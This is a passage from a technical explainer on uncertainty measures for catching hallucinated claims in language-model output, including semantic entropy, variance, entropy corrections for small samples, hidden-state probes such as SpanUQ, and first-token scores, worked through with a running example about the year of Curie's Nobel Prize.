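Suppose the six wordings of 1903 have a total probability of 0.42, the three wordings of 1911 have 0.15, and the single 1901 has 0.03. Dividing by the sum of 0.60 gives shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The entropy is then 0.75, compared with 0.90 when each draw counts equally. The 1901 continuation was one of the ten draws, but its share is now 0.05 instead of 0.10.

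Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer texts. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a product of 0.33, while ten give 0.11. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so that both texts count as 0.8. They admit that this length normalisation has little theoretical justification but say it has had some success in practice. The normalised values are no longer true probabilities and can add up to more than 1, so dividing them by their total is essential.

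The weighting changed after the 2023 paper. The older version averaged log-probabilities with equal weight for every sample, while the newer one weights each logarithm by the probability itself. Farquhar and colleagues note in their blog post that the two should have the same expected value.

Discrete entropy needs only the sampled texts and a way to compare them. The weighted version also needs token probabilities, which seem to add little on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two versions track each other closely, though the weighted one is more robust when a very rare meaning happens to appear too often in the sample.

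### Disagreement as a variance

The same shares also give a variance in the statistical sense, as long as the years don't enter the calculation as numbers. On a number line, 1911 is further from 1903 than 1901 is, but both are simply wrong. Each meaning therefore gets its own axis, so that 1903 becomes (1, 0, 0), 1911 becomes (0, 1, 0) and 1901 becomes (0, 0, 1). These three points are equally far apart.

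The mean of the ten points is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The squared distance from this mean is 0.26 for each 1903, 0.86 for each 1911 and 1.26 for the 1901. Averaged over the ten points, it comes to 0.54. A shorter formula gives the same value:

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$$

This is also the probability that two random draws from these ten, with replacement, differ in meaning. The variance is 0 when all samples have the same meaning and approaches 1 as they spread over more meanings. Entropy has no such upper limit and gives more weight to rare meanings.

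### Scoring the position or the written span

Both entropy and variance describe the position in the text where the system sampled. They are the same whichever year the model actually wrote there. The support fraction, by contrast, scores the written span:

| Year in the answer | Entropy at this position | Support fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 1911 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 1901 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

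A system that relies on entropy would treat the correct 1903 and the stray 1901 the same. This matters most when the model samples its visible answer at a high temperature, because the user may then see an unusual draw. With greedy decoding, the year in the visible answer will usually be the most common one, and the two scores will tend to agree more.

Entropy can differ even when the support fraction is the same. Suppose 60% of continuations agree with the written year, giving a support fraction of 0.6. If the other 40% all name one alternative, the entropy is 0.67, but if they are spread equally over four alternatives, it is 1.23. Entropy therefore separates doubt between two candidates from doubt among many, while the support fraction is a simpler measure of how often the model would have written the same year.

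If the written year is itself a random draw with the same shares, the variance is the average lack of support at a position before we know which year the model wrote. Lack of support, which is one minus the support fraction, is 0.4 with probability 0.6, 0.7 with probability 0.3, and 0.9 with probability 0.1. Its average is 0.54, the same as the variance.

SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, also scores what the model wrote, and it needs only the text of the model's responses. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, the method generates several more responses to the same prompt and checks how consistent each sentence of the original response is with each of them. A sentence that dates Curie's first prize to 1901 would score poorly if the other responses gave 1903.

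These extra responses start from the prompt rather than the middle of the answer, so an earlier mistake in the answer can't affect them. But some of them may never mention the prize, so they neither support nor contradict the sentence. The method also can't check anything until a sentence is complete.

### Measures without hard clusters

Every clustering method must decide whether "10 December 1903" and "1903" are the same or different. Graded measures use a degree of similarity instead. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) arranges the similarities between all pairs of answers in a square table, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1. It then computes the table's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much weight falls on each independent pattern of similarity. The score is their von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

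$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

If the similarities in the Curie example are all 1 within a year and 0 between years, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining seven are zero. The score is then 0.90, the same as the discrete semantic entropy. The two measures differ when some similarities are partial. Suppose again that three of the six continuations for 1903 give the full date, and that a full date and a bare year have a similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues become 0.57, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.03, and the score is 1.02. Strict clustering gave 1.31 for the same texts, so a questionable decision about the date changes the score much less here.

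This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it adds settings to choose, such as how to turn entailment scores into a valid table. McCabe and colleagues also consider it harder to interpret than semantic entropy.

INSIDE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, takes its embeddings from the answering model. Its EigenScore also uses the eigenvalues of these embeddings, but averages their logarithms instead of computing an entropy. The embeddings require almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced them, but only someone who can read the model's internal activations can use them. Hoche and colleagues also found that such embeddings can reflect the last words of a text too strongly. Contradictory pairs with a shared ending, like "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", received an average similarity of 0.87. This may be less of a problem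 for a continuation that stops right after the year, since the fact comes last.

SINdex keeps clusters but adjusts each share for how similar the cluster's members are. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share and *m<sub>c</sub>* is the average cosine similarity within the cluster, the score is

$$-\sum_c p_c m_c \ln (p_c m_c)$$

The Curie score rises only from 0.898 to 0.905 when the average similarity is 0.97 among the continuations for 1903 and 0.98 among those for 1911, and the single continuation for 1901 is counted as 1. Like Kernel Language Entropy, SINdex needs only texts and a model to compare them.

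SINdex can fall below plain entropy when clusters are small, although Abdaljalil and colleagues intend looser clusters to raise the score and argue that it can never fall below plain entropy. Their argument requires shares that add up to 1, and the adjusted shares no longer do. For ten samples in five clusters of two, with a similarity of 0.96 in each cluster, plain entropy is 1.61 and SINdex is 1.58. The error is slight because the threshold keeps similarities within a cluster high, but the adjustment can lower the score instead of raising it when the samples are most scattered.

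More recent work makes the entropy formula itself adjustable. Rényi entropy has an order *a* that controls how much rare meanings count:

$$H_a = \frac{1}{1-a} \ln \sum_c p_c^a$$

For the Curie shares, the Rényi entropy is 1.10 (ln 3) at order 0, which only counts the number of meanings. It approaches the ordinary entropy of 0.90 as the order approaches 1, falls to 0.78 at order 2, and approaches 0.51 at very high orders, where only the most common meaning matters. The order-2 value is the negative logarithm of the sum of squared shares, so it ranks positions in the same order as the variance. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) uses this version.

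Li and Du apply Rényi entropy to eigenvalues. They first multiply each pair's embedding similarity by its two-way entailment score and take the square root. A pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9 but an entailment score of only 0.1 has a combined similarity of 0.3, so texts that share a subject but contradict each other no longer get a high similarity. Each answer then belongs partly to several groups, which avoids hard clusters and dependence on order. The method needs only the texts, an embedding model and an entailment model.

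The final table in Li and Du's method still consists of averaged embeddings. Entailment influences which answers go into each average, but it doesn't change the embeddings. Suppose two contradictory answers are equally common and their embeddings have a similarity of 0.91. Even with perfect grouping, the entropy at order 1 would be only 0.18, compared with 0.69 for two fully distinct meanings. A lower threshold could compensate for some of this, but the method is still partly limited by embeddings that can represent contradictory answers as similar.

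### Why ten samples understate the entropy

Entropy from a small sample is too low on average, because some meanings don't appear in it. Suppose the true shares for Curie's prize are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. 1901 is then missing from 35% of batches of ten, and the average discrete entropy across all batches is 0.78 instead of 0.90. The gap grows with the number of possible answers. If a model chose among fifty years with equal probability, the true entropy would be 3.91, but ten samples can give at most 2.30.

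McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when estimating the number of species in a forest from limited sightings. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of meanings that appear exactly once by the number of samples. Only one meaning appears once among the ten Curie continuations, so the estimated probability that the next sample has a new meaning, called the missing mass, is 1/10. The coverage is the remaining 0.9.

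The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by the coverage *C* and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of size *n* could easily have missed:

$$-\sum_c \frac{C p_c \ln(C p_c)}{1-(1-C p_c)^n}$$

This raises the Curie entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. The correction fails when every sample has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. For that case, McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings from the eigenvalues of a similarity graph.

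They tested their combined estimator on five models, using the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the reference value. With ten samples from Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73. On multi-step questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell less, from 0.68 to 0.45. The reference value is also an estimate and may be somewhat low. Using the estimated number of meanings, without calculating entropy, they detected wrong answers about as well as with the best measures they tested.

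Two later papers develop the same approach. *SENECA* (2026) bases its entropy estimate for small samples on the missing mass. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines Good–Turing estimates with a graph of semantic similarities and reports that the gains are largest when the system can draw very few samples.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian correction. Instead of treating the observed shares as the truth, their method considers every set of shares that could have produced the sample and averages the entropy over them. It starts by acting as if it had already seen each of the *K* possible meanings α times. If *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of samples with meaning *c* and *N* is the total, the expected entropy is

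$$\psi(N + K\alpha + 1) - \sum_c \frac{n_c + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}\, \psi(n_c + \alpha + 1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With α set to 1, the Curie sample gives 0.91 if only three years are possible and 1.22 if there are five. Even ten identical answers give 0.25 if one other meaning is possible, which reflects the fact that unanimity in a small sample isn't proof of certainty.

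The result depends on *K*, which nobody knows in advance. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how often each number of meanings occurs from a small separate set of questions and average over the possibilities. They also use the probability of each sampled text as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If one wording of the answer 1903 has a probability of 0.9, the meaning 1903 has a probability of at least 0.9. With only two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.33, so even a single sample can be informative. Computing these limits requires access to token probabilities.

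Their program can stop sampling once its estimate is precise enough, which leaves more samples for difficult cases. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. In a live system, this could save time on spans where the first few continuations already agree.

The support fraction does not have this bias if the samples are independent of the written span. The variance does, but multiplying it by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes the bias exactly. For Curie, this raises the variance from 0.54 to 0.60, which is the share of sample pairs that disagree (27 of 45). McCabe and colleagues know of no unbiased entropy estimator that accounts for unseen meanings.

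Clustering errors can also partly offset the bias from small samples. McCabe and colleagues point out that splitting equivalent answers into separate clusters raises entropy, while a small sample that misses some meanings lowers it. A better comparison model could therefore leave the score too low. Developers who change the comparison model or the sampling should choose the threshold again.

### When all samples fall in one cluster

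If all ten continuations give the same year, the discrete entropy is zero, whether that year is 1903 or 1911. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets the samples were wrong for nearly half of the questions on which they all agreed.

Ma and colleagues try to tell these cases apart using the logits, the raw scores that go into softmax. Softmax keeps only the differences between these scores, so adding 10 to every score in the customer-support example would leave all four probabilities unchanged. They argue that the overall level matters, because logits tend to be higher when the training data included plenty of similar material.

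Their method defines the energy of a token as its logit with the sign reversed, by analogy with physics, where a state of low energy is more stable. It averages the energy over the tokens of each answer, adds up the averages within a cluster and divides by the total number of samples:

$$U(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s \in c} \frac{1}{T_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} -z_t$$

Here *n* is the number of samples, *T<sub>s</sub>* is the length of sample *s* in tokens, and *z<sub>t</sub>* is the logit of its token at position *t*. Suppose every token in the ten Curie continuations has a logit of 20. The energy is then −12 for the 1903 cluster, −6 for 1911 and −2 for 1901. Lower energy means less uncertainty. Semantic Energy is therefore a score for the written answer, like the support fraction, and in this example it equals that fraction multiplied by −20.

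When every sample falls in one cluster, the support fraction is always 1 and only the logits vary. Ma and colleagues tested this case separately with two models, using one Chinese and one English question set. Entropy gives every answer the same score here, so its AUROC was 0.50. Semantic Energy's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but would still rank many correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

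The method's theoretical basis is also weak. The usual training objective depends only on probabilities, so it does not directly fix the level of the logits, and a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another. The method also needs the logits, which are harder to obtain than token probabilities. For models that run on the system's own hardware, it adds little computation once the samples exist.

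### Combining meaning with token-level scores

Probability-weighted semantic entropy already combines the two levels, since it takes its clusters from the texts and its weights from token probabilities. Vipulanandan and colleagues also assess how far each text's probability can be trusted. They use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how strongly the probability reacts to small disturbances. They then move unstable probabilities towards 0.5, the least committed value, and keep stable ones close to the model's original figure before adding up the probabilities in each cluster.

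Other hybrid methods start from token entropy and try to exclude uncertainty about wording. Hoche and colleagues average the token entropies, weighting each token by its importance to the meaning. Their trained encoder represents each token as a vector, and longer vectors have more influence on the embedding of the whole text. Each token's weight is its vector's length divided by the sum of all the vector lengths in the answer.

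This needs the model's full next-token probabilities, one answer and one pass through the encoder. It raised the average AUROC from 0.64 to 0.68, but lowered AUROC on multi-step questions from 0.74 to 0.70.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the idea to the candidates for the next token. It accounts for the semantic relations between these candidates when computing the entropy, to try to distinguish a lack of knowledge from harmless differences in wording.

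Token-level variation is much less informative without a comparison of meaning. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* measures the variance of log-probabilities across samples at each token position. If one sample contains 1903 and another contains 1911, and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero even though the samples disagree. Two samples can also have different words at the same position merely because one begins with "in". The paper counts tokens as hallucinated if their variance exceeded 0.5, which was the case for 72% of tokens from the small model GPT-Neo and 27% from the larger Mistral 7B, but nobody checked whether those tokens were wrong.

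## Estimating the score without sampling

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer containing 30 spans that could be wrong. A system that samples ten continuations of ten tokens before each span generates 30 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 extra tokens, six times the length of the answer. Ten continuations form 45 pairs, and a two-way entailment test takes two checks per pair, so comparing every pair takes 90 checks per span, or 2,700 in total.

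Some of this is avoidable. Greedy clustering takes only 18 checks at a span where all ten continuations agree, and the support fraction never takes more than 20, because it compares each continuation only with the written span. The model can also generate the ten continuations in parallel. If a batch of ten takes about as long per token as a single text, each pause lasts about ten token steps, and 30 pauses add 300 steps to the answer's 500. The user would still wait 60% longer, not counting the time to compare meanings.

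Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the same uncertainty in the numbers that a model computes while it writes a single answer.

### Semantic entropy probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a long list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. The procedure is:

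1. Let the model answer a question greedily, and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, cluster them by meaning and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then find the threshold that best divides the entropies into a low group and a high group.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from the saved hidden state which group a question belongs to.

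The best threshold in step 3 minimises the sum of squared distances between each entropy and the mean of its group. If six questions have entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.6.

The classifier is a logistic regression. If *h* is the hidden state, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant, the predicted probability of high entropy is

$$P(\text{high}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

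Once the probe is trained, the system reads one hidden state and computes one weighted sum, with no need for samples or an entailment model. Training doesn't require correct answers to the questions, because the labels come entirely from the model's own samples.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probe on hidden states from two positions. At the end of the answer, it distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and the questions. At the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, it did only slightly worse. Some of the highest values are less impressive than they look, because one set of biomedical questions includes many yes-or-no questions, which have few possible meanings as answers and so tend to keep entropy low. A probe could score well on that set just by recognising them.

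Another experiment gives better evidence that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, from a cluster around 0.9 to lower values, even though its training data included no such passages.

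The probes took less computation than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they detected wrong answers less well. They outperformed probes trained directly on correctness by about 2 to 11 AUROC points when the questions came from a dataset unlike the training data. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it may be easier to read from a hidden state than truth, which depends on the outside world.

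None of these tests took place in the middle of a long answer; the longest answers were single sentences of about 100 characters. For streaming, the probe that reads the end of the question is more useful, since it runs before the language model generates the text being judged. A developer could adapt it by cutting answers just before names and dates, sampling ten continuations at each cut and training a probe on the hidden state there. Kossen and colleagues suggest training on ordinary unlabelled text, which would provide many places to cut. But samples that change the subject would inflate the measured entropy here too, and the probe would learn to reproduce those false alarms.

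### SpanUQ: finding spans and scoring them together

*SpanUQ* describes a larger probe that works on whole answers and gives each span its own score. To make the training labels, the researchers had Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, answer 20,000 prompts greedily and then sampled 20 more answers to each at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.6 split every greedy answer into single claims and marked where each one appeared in the text. It then judged whether each sampled answer supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is

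$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting samples}}{\text{supporting samples} + \text{contradicting samples}}$$

If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, the label is 4/16, or 0.25. This is one minus the support fraction, excluding the samples that don't mention the claim. Each sample starts from the prompt rather than from the middle of the answer, so a sample that changes the subject is excluded rather than mistaken for a contradiction.

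Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim makes its label more sensitive to errors. The researchers state that one misjudged sample can change a label by at most 0.05, but this is true only if all 20 samples take a position. If only two mention the claim, one misjudgment can change the label by 0.5. About 6% of the spans had no label because no sample mentioned them, and the researchers dropped these.

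The probe has about 25 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model it reads. It processes an answer in four stages:

1. It averages the hidden states from three layers just past the middle of the model and compresses each token's list from 5,120 numbers to 512.
2. A small transformer, the kind of network that language models also use, combines information across the tokens of the answer.
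3. A decoder with 32 search slots looks through the result. Each slot can settle on one span and predict where it starts and ends, or remain unused.
4. For each span, the probe predicts a distribution over possible labels and takes its mean as the score. It then feeds the scores back into the decoder for a second pass and combines both estimates.

The spans may overlap, so one phrase can belong to two claims. The limit of 32 slots is about twice what the average answer in the dataset needs, at about 15 spans. The 30-span answer in the cost example would nearly fill the slots, and an answer with more than 32 spans would need more slots or several passes over separate parts of the text.

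The researchers trained a separate probe for each of five models. With one training run per model, AUROC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, AUROC was lower for every model, ranging from 0.884 to 0.930. The probes added less than 3% to the time the models took to write an answer.

This AUROC measures how well the probe predicts whether at least half of the samples that mention a claim contradict it, not how well the probe detects false claims. Nobody checked whether the claims were true when making the labels, so a false claim that appears in all 20 samples has a label of zero, and a low probe score for it counts as correct.

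On Qwen3-14B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.808 for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. But SelfCheckGPT gave every span in an answer the same score in this test, so it couldn't rank the spans within an answer. None of the competing methods resampled individual spans. The labels are themselves a span-level sampling score, so sampling 20 answers and checking each claim against them would score perfectly on this test.

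The researchers also tested the labels against the truth. Five people who had not worked on the project checked 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers, citing an outside source for every judgment:

| Label | Spans | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

Disagreement is clearly a good guide to error here, but the lowest group has so many spans that it contains about 91 of the roughly 372 false ones. The samples mostly agreed on these claims, which make up nearly a quarter of the errors, so even a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would rate them as safe.

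The probe's own scores also tracked the human judgments. When the researchers discarded the 20% of spans with the highest scores, the share of false spans fell from 18.6% to 10.5%. The 400 discarded spans contained about 204 of the 372 errors and 196 correct claims. This result is useful but much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.939 suggests.

The probe also needs a finished answer. The researchers trained it on complete responses and didn't test it on partial ones, so its accuracy on half-written answers is unknown. A system could rerun it after every sentence, since each run takes less than 50 milliseconds. But one of its inputs is each span's position as a fraction of the response's length, which would change as the text grew. The probe would also lack the later sentences that were available in training.

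Each model needs its own probe, because hidden states differ between models. Preparing the data for one model took about 40 GPU-hours of sampling and about $1,000 of calls to Claude, and training took 2.7 to 9.3 hours on a single GPU. Updating the model would probably require repeating at least some of this work.

### What the first token reveals

A streaming system can use the probabilities of the next token without training anything. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested how much they reveal at the start of a short answer. Their program skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token that carries content. It takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes their entropy *H*. The confidence score is

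$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 candidate tokens are equally likely. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.81.

Gabriel and Wang compared this score with the support fraction from ten samples, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the support fraction, and needed about one-eleventh of the computation for generation. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so they conclude that the two methods perform about equally well. Some of the difference may arise because a support fraction from ten samples can take only 11 values, which leaves many questions tied.

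Token entropy does very well even though it mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, and the format of the questions probably helps. A short answer usually begins with the name itself, which leaves little room for different wordings. In a full sentence, a model might start with "Paris" or "The" with equal probability. The score would then be 0.85, although both versions give the same capital.

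The first token's probabilities can also miss uncertainty about the answer. If the model writes years in two tokens, such as "19" and "03", it may give "19" a high probability but spread the probability for the second token over many options. The same problem occurs when two candidate names share a first name. For spans like these, a system has to look at later tokens as well.

However, later tokens in a hallucinated passage are often uninformative. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Four older models (three versions of Llama 2, plus Mistral 7B) had written the answers from source material, so many of the errors were claims that the source contradicted or didn't support. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an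 AUROC close to 0.8. For the tokens after it, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

This is probably because the probabilities reflect a choice only at the point where the model makes it. A model may give several towns similar probabilities, but once it has written the first token of "Leeds", the rest of the name is nearly certain.

Averaging entropy over a span can therefore hide a peak at one token. If the first of seven tokens has an entropy of 1.4 and the others have 0.1 each, the average is only 0.29. This may be one reason average token entropy did poorly in the *SpanUQ* experiments, where its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.60. Taking the highest entropy in the span, or the entropy at its start, would preserve the peak.

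An AUROC of 0.8 probably overstates how well this would work in a live system. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with all the tokens outside hallucinated passages, including function words and the predictable ends of names. A detector has the harder task of distinguishing the start of a false name from the start of a true one, when a model often has several plausible continuations at both points. The results also varied greatly between answers.

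### Comparing the candidates for the next token

Claim-conditioned probability, a method that Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and other researchers published in 2024, tries to remove the doubt about wording without sampling any text. It looks at the most probable alternatives to a word that the model wrote and puts each one in its place. An entailment model then judges whether the changed text agrees with the original, contradicts it or makes a different kind of claim. The score for the written word is

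$$\frac{\text{probability of the agreeing candidates}}{\text{probability of the agreeing and contradicting candidates}}$$

Suppose the model has written "She was born in 1954", and the candidates after "in" were "1954" with a probability of 0.5, "1955" with 0.2 and "Leeds" with 0.3. The method ignores "Leeds" because it is a place, not a year. The score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71, which reflects only the uncertainty about the year.

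The method multiplies the scores of the words in a claim to score the whole claim. It still needs an entailment model, but it reuses probabilities that the language model has already computed. Its main limitation is that it covers only the next token. A candidate token may begin several different names or years, which leaves its meaning unclear until the model has written the rest. Sampling avoids this problem because it generates every alternative to the end of the span.

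Kernel Token Contradiction has the same limitation, but it scores the position instead of the words that the model chose.

### Variance across layers

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure variance between a model's layers rather than between different answers. Their method, SIVR, compares the hidden states that different layers produce for the same token, on the assumption that uncertainty shows up as a wide spread.

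SIVR computes three numbers for each token. One is the token entropy. Another is the generalised variance, which measures roughly how much space the hidden states from all the layers take up. The last is the circular variance, which measures how far they point in different directions. If each layer's hidden state is scaled to length 1 and written as *h<sub>l</sub>*, and there are *m* of them, the circular variance is

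$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} h_l \right\rVert$$

It is 0 if all of them point the same way. For two hidden states at right angles, it is 0.29.

A small transformer reads these numbers for every token in order, along with a compressed version of the hidden states, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. The order matters because the signal can be brief. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalised variance settles after the opening words and then jumps at "Portugal".

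The classifier learns from answers that a program has marked right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. It therefore detects errors rather than estimating semantic variance, though it serves the same purpose. On trivia questions put to Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROC was 0.89 and the computation took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.84 and 5.20 seconds for semantic entropy.

The classifier's advantage depends on questions being similar to its training data. Srey and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, using Ministral-8B and seven datasets. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the full method and 0.61 with only the three variance and entropy features. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.66 for the same model and datasets. A classifier that used only hidden states did no better than chance. These results are more relevant to a general chatbot, whose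 users may ask about anything, than results on questions similar to the training data.

SIVR is also awkward for checking spans because it can miss a single wrong word in an otherwise fluent answer and can flag correct answers that contain rare or technical terms. Many wrong names and dates are single-word errors. Srey and colleagues score whole responses and leave use during generation to future work.

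### Sampling only where it is needed

A signal that takes little compute can replace sampling or be used to decide where sampling is worthwhile. Gabriel and Wang recommend their score as the first stage of a larger system. *SpanUQ* proposes accepting spans with low scores, checking those with intermediate scores lightly, and reserving the most intensive checks for those with the highest scores. Neither team tested a two-stage system, but their results help show what one could achieve.

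Token probabilities can show that some spans almost certainly don't need sampling. At temperature 1, the probability that a new continuation repeats the written span exactly is the product of the span's token probabilities. If a date has three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the product is 0.94. A new continuation would then give the same date at least 94% of the time, so the true support fraction is at least 0.94 and ten samples would add almost nothing. Ciosek and colleagues use the same kind of lower bound to get more information from each sample.

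A low product may reflect uncertainty about the date or only about how to word it, so sampling and comparing meanings can help with these spans.

Any first stage that skips more than the near-certain spans will miss some errors. The human judgments of Qwen3-14B's spans give an idea of the trade-off. Suppose that the 30-span answer follows the same pattern, and that the system samples only at the spans that the SpanUQ probe scores highest:

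| Share of spans sampled | Extra tokens | Share of all errors among those spans |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 55% |
| 40% | 1,200 | 75% |
| 60% | 1,800 | 86% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 100% |

The last column is an upper limit on the system's recall, because the second stage can't catch an error at a span it never examines. If the second stage detects 80% of the errors at the spans it examines, a system that samples at 20% of the spans finds only 44% of all errors. The probe also needs the whole answer, so a live system would have to use another signal, which might select spans less well.

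The second stage must also add information that the first one lacks. SpanUQ's probe estimates disagreement between samples, so taking new samples will often confirm its false alarms. An audit of 45 true claims with labels of at least 0.5 found that the model's samples really had contradicted each other for 40 of them, so resampling would probably flag most of those claims again.

Token entropy works better alongside sampling, because comparing the meanings of sampled answers can show which high-entropy spans reflect only a choice of wording. Short answers have few such spans. When Gabriel and Wang combined their first-token score with the support fraction, AUROC rose by only 0.021 on average. The gain was larger on TriviaQA (0.029), whose answers they describe as longer and more varied in wording, than on PopQA (0.013). Full sentences can vary even more in wording, so sampling may add more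 there than it did on either dataset.

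## Which errors raise the score and which do not

A claim can be true or false, and the model's samples can agree or disagree about it, which makes four cases. The human check of 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers, described in the previous section, gives a rough idea of how common each case is. Here the samples "agree" if fewer than a fifth of those that mention the claim contradict it:

| | Samples agree | Samples disagree |
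|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 1,471 | 156 |
| Claim is false | 91 | 282 |

True claims on which the samples agree are mostly facts that the model has learned well, so it gives nearly all of its probability to the correct meaning. False claims on which the samples disagree are confabulations, where the model spreads its probability over several plausible answers.

A false claim can also appear in every sample if the training text repeated a mistake or something in the prompt leads the model to one wrong answer. The probability is then as concentrated on that answer as it would be on a well-known fact.

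A true claim can vary between samples because the question has several right answers, or because the model made a lucky guess. The earlier audit suggests that lucky guesses are common in this dataset. Flagging one counts as a false alarm, though many readers would want to see the flag.

The score depends only on how the samples divide among meanings, so it can separate well-learned facts, which score low, from confabulations, which score high. But errors that the model repeats across samples also score low, and correct answers score high if they vary in meaning.

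The conference paper "Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering" concludes that such methods measure a model's consistency with itself and can't detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently. This is true, but consistency and correctness are related. In the table above, 94% of the claims on which the samples agree are true, compared with 36% of the others.

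### Why agreement usually goes with truth

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this relationship. It defines semantic confidence as the share of samples that have the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches its accuracy. For example, across questions where 70% of the samples agree on an answer, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

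Nobody trains models to do this, but ordinary training may produce it as a side effect. During training, a model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose that on some group of questions it gives its favourite meaning a probability of 0.7, but this meaning is right only 60% of the time. If we treat each question as a choice between the favourite and everything else, the average penalty is

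$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the penalty to 0.673. Training should produce such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty.

The adjustment is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, which may be "The" or "It's". It can do this only if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but less so for a long calculation. The researchers proved some steps of this argument and only weaker versions of others, so they call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

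Their experiments support it. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

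Base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. A detector based on semantic variance would raise many false alarms on these problems.

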